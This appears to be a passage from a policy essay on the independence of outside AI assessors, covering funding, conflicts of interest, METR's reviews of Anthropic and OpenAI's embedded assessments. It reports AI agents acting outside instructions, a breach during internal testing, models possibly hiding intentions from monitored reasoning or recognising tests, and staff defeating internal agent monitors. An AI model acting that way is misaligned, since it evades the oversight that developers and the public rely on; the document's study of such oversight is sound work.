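An AI board would have a harder job than the PCAOB, whose inspectors can compare an audit with written standards. Without such standards for AI, the board could do little to judge whether an assessor had reached the right conclusion. It could still check who paid for the assessment, who owned shares and who had recently changed jobs, and it could rerun a sample of the tests. That would be useful because assessors now mostly write and enforce their own independence rules.

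### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the best-known set of such rules. More than 100 people signed its open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They ask all frontier AI companies to accept embedded assessors on five conditions:

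1. **Independence.** Assessors keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, don't do other significant business with them, and don't offer any reward that depends on the findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** A company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say publicly where they disagree, with each other or with its employees.
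3. **Transparency.** Assessors can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't punish assessors for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and their funding survives such findings.
5. **Access.** Assessors see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

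The second and fourth conditions add the most to the usual rules about money, because an assessor with a fixed fee and no shares in the company may still go bankrupt after one lawsuit.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such conditions down. Its independence rules include a check on assessors' employment and a duty to disclose ownership by a competitor. METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce were early adopters.

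In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules have large gaps. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. A competitor may control the assessor as long as the assessor discloses its ownership, and the rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates this with a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an assessment organisation. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While the founder is assessing his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

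Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could require assessors to list employers and consulting clients from the past three years and to report any job offer at once. It could also forbid a company's competitors from controlling its assessor, since a rival's assessor has a motive to find fault. Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with an assessor's hope of future access. He is right that disclosure doesn't help much with that, because every assessor that depends on invitations has the same hope and so has nothing unusual to disclose.

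Other groups have similar rules. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI assurance levels also covers equity, cooling-off periods and disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out assessors that hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's assessment.

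Rules about owning shares in the company are a small burden, because an assessor can sell the shares or assess a different company. Cooling-off periods are a greater burden because the field is so small. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would put off many of the people best able to assess AI systems. A one-year ban on joining the company they have just assessed seems proportionate.

When an outside assessor hires people from the company, the sensible rule is that they may explain how the company's systems work but may not judge anything they helped to build. An engineer who helps to train a model in March and joins the assessor in June is no longer the company's employee, but she is still one of that model's front-line developers. MEASURE 1.3 expressly excludes such developers only when it describes internal experts, so a careless reader could let her assess her own work.

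### Who should pay for the assessment?

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assessed company | Quick to arrange, with enough money for skilled staff | The company can take its business elsewhere |
| Philanthropists | The assessor needs no fee from the company | Donors may own shares in AI companies, or lose interest |
| A pool funded by several companies | No single company can cut an assessor's income | The companies may control the pool together |
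| An insurer | It loses money if the assessor overlooks a risk that it covers | It has little reason to look for harm outside the policy |
| A regulator or other public body | It can have legal power to demand access and impose penalties | Budgets and political priorities change |

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it assesses to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops better mechanisms. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants and investments from those companies. A client therefore can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the result, but it can still hire another assessor next time. Credit rating agencies could still lose clients this way even after they agreed to charge upfront.

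*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed assessors, although Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing the assessment fee. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's models. That looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter's signatories want to exclude, and it is uncomfortably similar to Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron.

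Having insurers pay for assessments is attractive because an accurate report helps an insurer avoid selling cheap cover for a dangerous system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rajiv Dattani signed the open letter, is trying to build a business on this idea. But policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident causes $5 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of it. Insurers are therefore better placed to pay for assessments of a customer-service agent than of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

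A pool funded by a compulsory levy has the best evidence behind it, based on the results from Gujarat, provided that somebody other than the companies runs it. A voluntary pool is weaker, because a company that dislikes its report can stop contributing. Until a compulsory pool exists, philanthropic funding is probably the least bad choice for the riskiest systems. If a company has to pay its assessor directly, it should commit several years of fees in advance, so that an honest report in the first year doesn't put the second year's fees at risk.

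### Researchers who work without a contract

Some outside assessors avoid most of these problems by working without a contract, as in *Gender Shades*. They have no fee to lose, but a company can still close their accounts, because many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, which safety tests involve. They may also worry about laws against computer misuse.

A company can cut off outside researchers who depend on it for access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, and the researchers said it was silencing them. Either way, the study depended on Facebook's willingness to allow it.

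A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, to protect researchers who follow certain rules, such as testing in good faith, staying away from other people's data and reporting serious flaws before publishing them. The workshop that Stanford HAI wrote up ended with calls for legal safe harbours for outside assessors of AI. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from losing their accounts. The technical kind may matter more in practice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought their problems came from companies' control of their own platforms.

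If the company offering a safe harbour decides who is acting in good faith, it can still exclude its harshest critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted universities could approve researchers instead. Safe harbours require little of companies and would allow many more people to test their products. But they protect only black-box testing, so assessors still couldn't see a company's training records or internal incidents unless the company invited them to or a law required it.

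### The dispute over METR

METR is the hardest case because it has handled the funding problem better than most assessors and still faces serious doubts about its independence. It studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in late 2023. At first it avoided the word "auditor". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and denied that it had provided meaningful oversight. By October 2026, it had a team inside Anthropic with employee-like access.

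METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept access to models and large amounts of free use. Its stated policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any particular donor.

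#### The case against METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The first reason relies partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

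*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing assessors too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

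Others object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of the Forum's members as part of a network that grew on this money and shares staff with the industry. Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors.

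Some donors also have ties to the companies. METR lists money from Schmidt Sciences and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. This doesn't show that either man has tried to influence METR or still owns the shares. But a rule that excludes a $1,000 donation from an Anthropic engineer and admits a large gift from an early investor seems to address the smaller risk.

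#### How METR and its defenders reply

METR's spokesperson told the news outlet Axios that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging their models. This is a fair point about skill, but METR would answer the charge of bias better by saying which staff with close ties to those companies worked on which report.

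The best reply is that METR criticises the companies in public. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on AI systems automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. It published this judgement along with an updated review of the changes Anthropic planned. An assessor entirely under Anthropic's influence would have been unlikely to do that. But one critical review can't show that METR criticises the companies as often or as strongly as an assessor with no ties to them would.

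The best evidence on this question comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR writes that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let any company withdraw without the public finding out, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions despite this.

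Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, but an assessor with no access to lose might have worked harder to find out whether the claim was true. METR took no money from any of the four companies, so the pressure came only from its need for access.

#### Which criticisms hold up

SE Gyges is right about assessors' authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from law, and the bank can't make them leave. METR can't do much about this difference by changing its own rules. A law or a binding multi-year agreement would help far more than a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

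The social ties are a real problem, and METR could reduce them by itself. It could move out of the shared building and keep anyone with a partner, housemate or close former colleague at a company off assessments of that company. Disclosing that "some" staff have such ties is honest, but readers can't tell from it whether those staff wrote the report they are reading. Excluding these staff would leave a smaller team for each assessment, and critics already consider METR too small.

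The complaint about effective altruism is harder to judge, because friendship with Anthropic's staff could make METR too gentle, while a shared belief that AI may cause a catastrophe could make it too alarmed. These biases might partly cancel out, but nobody should rely on that. Believing that AI is dangerous is not a conflict of interest in the way that having a spouse at the company or owning its shares is. Most people who choose careers in testing for catastrophic risks will hold some version of that belief.

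Firms such as Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen also assess AI systems for clients. Replacing METR with one of them would exchange social ties for commercial ones and probably lose some expertise. Using both kinds of assessor makes more sense, because two nonprofits with the same donors, overlapping boards and friends in the same companies may well share blind spots. A company that wants a second opinion after METR's should look for an assessor outside METR's circle, even if the most obvious candidates are all in it.

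## What happened when outside assessors worked inside AI companies?

METR did most of this work. Between August 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, studied four companies at once, and put staff inside Anthropic. It also wrote most of the public accounts of the work, so doubts about its ties to Anthropic apply to those accounts as well as to the reviews. But METR usually publishes the terms it worked under, so readers can see how its access grew and how much of what it learned became public.

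### METR's first review of Anthropic, August to October 2025

A risk report is a developer's account of the risks its models pose and why it considers them acceptable. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote one about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The report covered nine ways a model acting on its own could set up a later catastrophe, such as by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

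A small METR team began its review on 20 August, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October. The team read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and samples of test data. It could also question Anthropic staff through a shared Slack channel.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had never penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This is a good check because those employees can't repeat the official answers. METR managed only one such interview before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

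The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in three of its models. Anthropic had apparently not looked hard enough until METR asked a precise question, though nothing suggests that it had lied.

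An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals or recognise a test almost instinctively, without reasoning about it in writing. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because the model's abilities were limited.

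A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR also judged the redactions in the risk report to be reasonable. But it could not publish the answers to the checklist or verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power that went into Opus 4 compared with earlier models. That estimate mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers had to trust METR's decision to accept it.

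### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, February to May 2026

METR's second review covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review ran from 11 February to 4 March, and METR published it on 12 March. This time Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. But Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. Anthropic also had a narrower right to redact, which it used once, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model.

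METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections. Anthropic's alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without human help.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the review, and some answers revealed weaknesses in its evidence. Its scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.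 METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended its review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had written before outsiders commented. This is good practice. An appendix to the second review lists the dropped issues, so readers can see what Anthropic improved after METR's comments.

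The third review, published on 8 May, covered another Anthropic report from February. METR examined the section on whether AI could automate research and development, particularly AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The main problem was a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes in detail.

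The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Of the 16 respondents, three first answered that this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

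In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. By May it had learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. The missing answer hardly changes the risk, but METR had relied on Anthropic's summary and had already repeated the error in one published review.

A more serious flaw was that the survey's lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Anthropic could have reported the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero. The survey's title and wording also suggested that Anthropic expected to rule the danger out. METR also doubted, because of its earlier research, that people can judge how much AI helps them at work.

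METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of evidence that was not in the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and METR also relied on the lack of public reports of the model doing so in any key field. The March review relied on public use in a similar way. This was sensible for a model already on sale, but nobody outside a company can observe a model that the company uses only internally. Reviewers of such a model would have to rely much more on the kind of evidence that METR had found inadequate.

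METR staff also attacked companies' defences directly. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in March in which one employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. This seems an excellent use of one or two people's time compared with a long argument about how to interpret a survey, although it answers a narrower question.

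### The four-company pilot, February to March 2026

METR ran its first assessment of several companies from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy, says the public report is over 300 pages long.

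The assessment covered each company as a whole rather than one model before its release, so it could address risks from internal use. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to stop.

The companies could decide which of their non-public information METR published, but the public report did not need their approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. This arrangement was a clear improvement on METR's separate reviews that spring, over which Anthropic still held a veto.

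In return, METR made the concessions described earlier, including letting any company leave without the public finding out. This can distort the results, because the company with the most embarrassing private report has the most reason to leave. If a fifth company had withdrawn after reading its private report, the public report could have looked the same.

METR also admits that it set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and that its need for good relationships influenced where it set that bar. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. METR may have judged correctly each time, but it was deciding what readers needed to know while trying to stay on good terms with the companies that wanted the information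 removed. It would have been better to mark every redaction, as Anthropic had done in its 2025 risk report.

### The Hugging Face breach and the September pledges

Every earlier review had depended on a company's invitation, and most had ended within weeks. This arrangement seemed inadequate after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, because the breach had happened during internal testing, before any outsider had reason to look.

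Outside assessors began reviewing the breach after the damage was done. On 28 July, METR set out which questions an external investigation of such an incident should answer and what access investigators might need. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the breach, and METR later published what it called a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about it on 30 September. Investigating after an incident can explain what went wrong, but investigators still have to ask the company for the logs.

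From late August, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded assessors, and said Anthropic would do so even if the others did not, a pledge SE Gyges quotes. The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

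In October, Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison of the new assessors to bank supervisors, although METR has none of the supervisors' legal authority. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so the public may learn more from METR than from a bank examiner.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI kept their promises

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

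OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four assessors. Each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
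- **Transluce** will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz (2026) gives these scopes and Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two companies' arrangements differ most in how freely the assessors can look around.

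| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | One defined task each, or two for METR |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal systems | Tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, records and documents selected for each task, with no access to internal Slack |
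| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, possibly including evidence for a conclusion |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in Anthropic, and no financial or operational dependence on it | Disclosure and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff |
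| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI also has unusual rules about how assessors can use what its staff tell them. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for most of June, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

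There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be wrong or repeating gossip. But it also means OpenAI knows which statements Apollo is trying to confirm and may be able to guess who made them. That would worry cautious employees at any time, and more so a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least one of whom says he was dismissed over contact with METR.

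Transluce faces a different restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model and badly on the internal one, it can publish only the first finding. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to delay a release, but most of the committee's members also sit on OpenAI's board.

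Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to assessment. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in the news outlet *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. The work may well make OpenAI's training safer, but independent reviewers of that training should not count Goodfire's approval as an outside assessment.

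#### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors could read the company's Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

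OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government, and its announcement did not mention Altman's September pledge.

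The lack of standards is a weak excuse. The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions, and Anthropic had offered much wider access a month earlier, when standards were no better. Ahmad's answer is stronger. Apollo can reach a clear result because it has four claims to check against the evidence, whereas an assessor invited simply to look around may come back with only a general impression.

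But a narrow scope works only if somebody has already thought of the right question. Early signs of trouble, such as the messages between agents that an OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face breach, tend to come up in a chat channel long before anyone writes them up in a document. An assessor who can't read the channel has to know enough to ask about them. Mowshowitz seems right that it is good OpenAI agreed to the pilot at all, and with credible assessors, but that it is not what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will better test whether the pilot was a first step toward that promise or a substitute for it.

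Apollo Research's most valuable protection may be its right to explain the limits on its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or refused, so readers should find out if, for example, OpenAI turns down a request for monitoring logs. Transluce was only starting in early December 2026 and had no results yet.

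### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving

The most important report from an embedded team so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. If each model helps to build its successor faster, safety work and outside review may not keep up.

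According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The work began before Amodei's pledge and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

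METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 result might be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

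METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If overall progress was 1.9 times as fast, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone would have made it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Overall speedups of 1.3 and 3 would give a range of about 1.2 to 2.6. So the evidence is fairly strong that AI was speeding up the work, but it isn't enough to show whether AI had doubled the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

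#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had a right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

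Anthropic's reason is plausible. If METR had described exactly how AI makes research faster, competitors could have copied the method, and publishing the evidence would have increased the risk it was meant to measure. But Anthropic would also want to keep such a method secret for commercial reasons. Readers who haven't seen the redacted passages can't tell how many of them the safety argument covers.

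It is also unclear how this fits the terms Anthropic announced in October, which limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, perhaps because the work, which started in August, was under an older agreement. The narrower terms won't deserve much credit until they produce a less heavily redacted report.

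#### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's private report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

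The public statement was true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but the 1.5% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, and readers of the private report that it was roughly at the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, so the timing doesn't prove that METR's review changed Anthropic's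 mind.

### What the outsiders found, and what readers had to trust

In every one of these reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion that the danger from the models was low. Its findings were mostly about how well Anthropic's evidence supported that conclusion. The company had underestimated the pressure on the chain of thought, miscounted a survey answer, and described a roughly twofold speed-up as less than twofold. All three errors made the situation look safer or more certain than it was, as one would expect if authors tend to read their own evidence favourably. In the other direction, Anthropic had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could hide a harmful task. Four errors are too few to measure a bias, but someone outside the company found or drew out each of them in a document that Anthropic's staff had already prepared for review.

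Anthropic responded mainly by correcting reports, adding explanations and disclosing more about training. There is no public sign that any of these reviews stopped or delayed a model. The reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 could hardly have done so, because customers were already using those models when the reviews began. A company that wants an assessment to affect a decision has to start it before making the decision.

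As METR's access grew, more of its evidence was also secret. In 2025, it saw a modest amount of private evidence and thought Anthropic's few redactions were reasonable. By November 2026, it had spent eleven weeks inside the company, and most of its best evidence was secret. Its verdict was much better informed, but readers had less chance to check it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis that relies on secret data.

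Readers also depend on what the company chose to show assessors. METR asked good questions, but Anthropic supplied the survey summaries, the answers about training and most of the records. A company that wanted to deceive its assessors could probably have done so in the earlier reviews, because METR interviewed only one employee in 2025 and relied mainly on written answers in early 2026. Deception would have been harder by late 2026, when METR had 15 interviews and direct access to data, but that evidence doesn't rule it out.

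A second assessor could reduce this dependence without revealing secrets. It would read the same unredacted evidence as METR and publish only whether it agreed with each conclusion. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessments of two competing companies. This is another reason to choose a second assessor without close ties to METR. Anthropic already has other assessors under contract and could try a second review on the November report by giving one of them the evidence that was redacted.

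## When and how should domain experts, users and affected communities be consulted?

An assessor who has read all of an AI company's logs may still not know what a good reply to a suicidal person looks like, or which figures a loan officer makes up to get past a compulsory field. MEASURE 1.3 therefore calls for consulting people who do know such things, including domain experts, users and affected communities, as well as involving independent assessors. Affected communities are the people whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it.

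### What each group knows

Domain experts know what harm an error can do in their field. A debt adviser could tell a lender that wrongly approving a loan sometimes harms the borrower more than wrongly refusing one. Users know how people use the system in practice. Affected people know about harms that nobody has measured. A seasonal labourer might explain that he falls behind on payments every February and catches up every June, and that a refusal sends him to another lender who charges three times as much.

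These groups also judge success differently. According to *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026), evaluators of mental health tools often settle for good benchmark scores. Clinicians and other users look for changes in symptoms, daily functioning and safety over time. Social scientists ask whether a tool fits people's work, whether they trust it and whether it reaches them equitably.

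| Group | When to ask | A question for the lender to ask | What they may not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain experts | Before developers choose what the model predicts | Is a missed payment a good sign of a bad loan? | How beginners or customers will behave |
| Users | During trials and after release | When do you ignore the score? | What happens to applicants afterwards |
| Affected people | Before the lender commits to the product, and after its first decisions | What did you do after we refused you? | Which part of the system caused the harm |

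Consulting people lets them try to persuade whoever decides, but it doesn't give them any power over the decision, such as a vote on the release or the right to delay it. MEASURE 1.3 calls only for consultation, so the lender could listen to twenty seasonal workers and still launch the model unchanged.

A lender can sometimes reasonably consult loan applicants without giving them the power to decide. Applicants want loans, and they would not bear the losses if the lender approved too many. But before people agree to take part, the lender should tell them whether they will have influence or power, because many will assume they have more say than they do.

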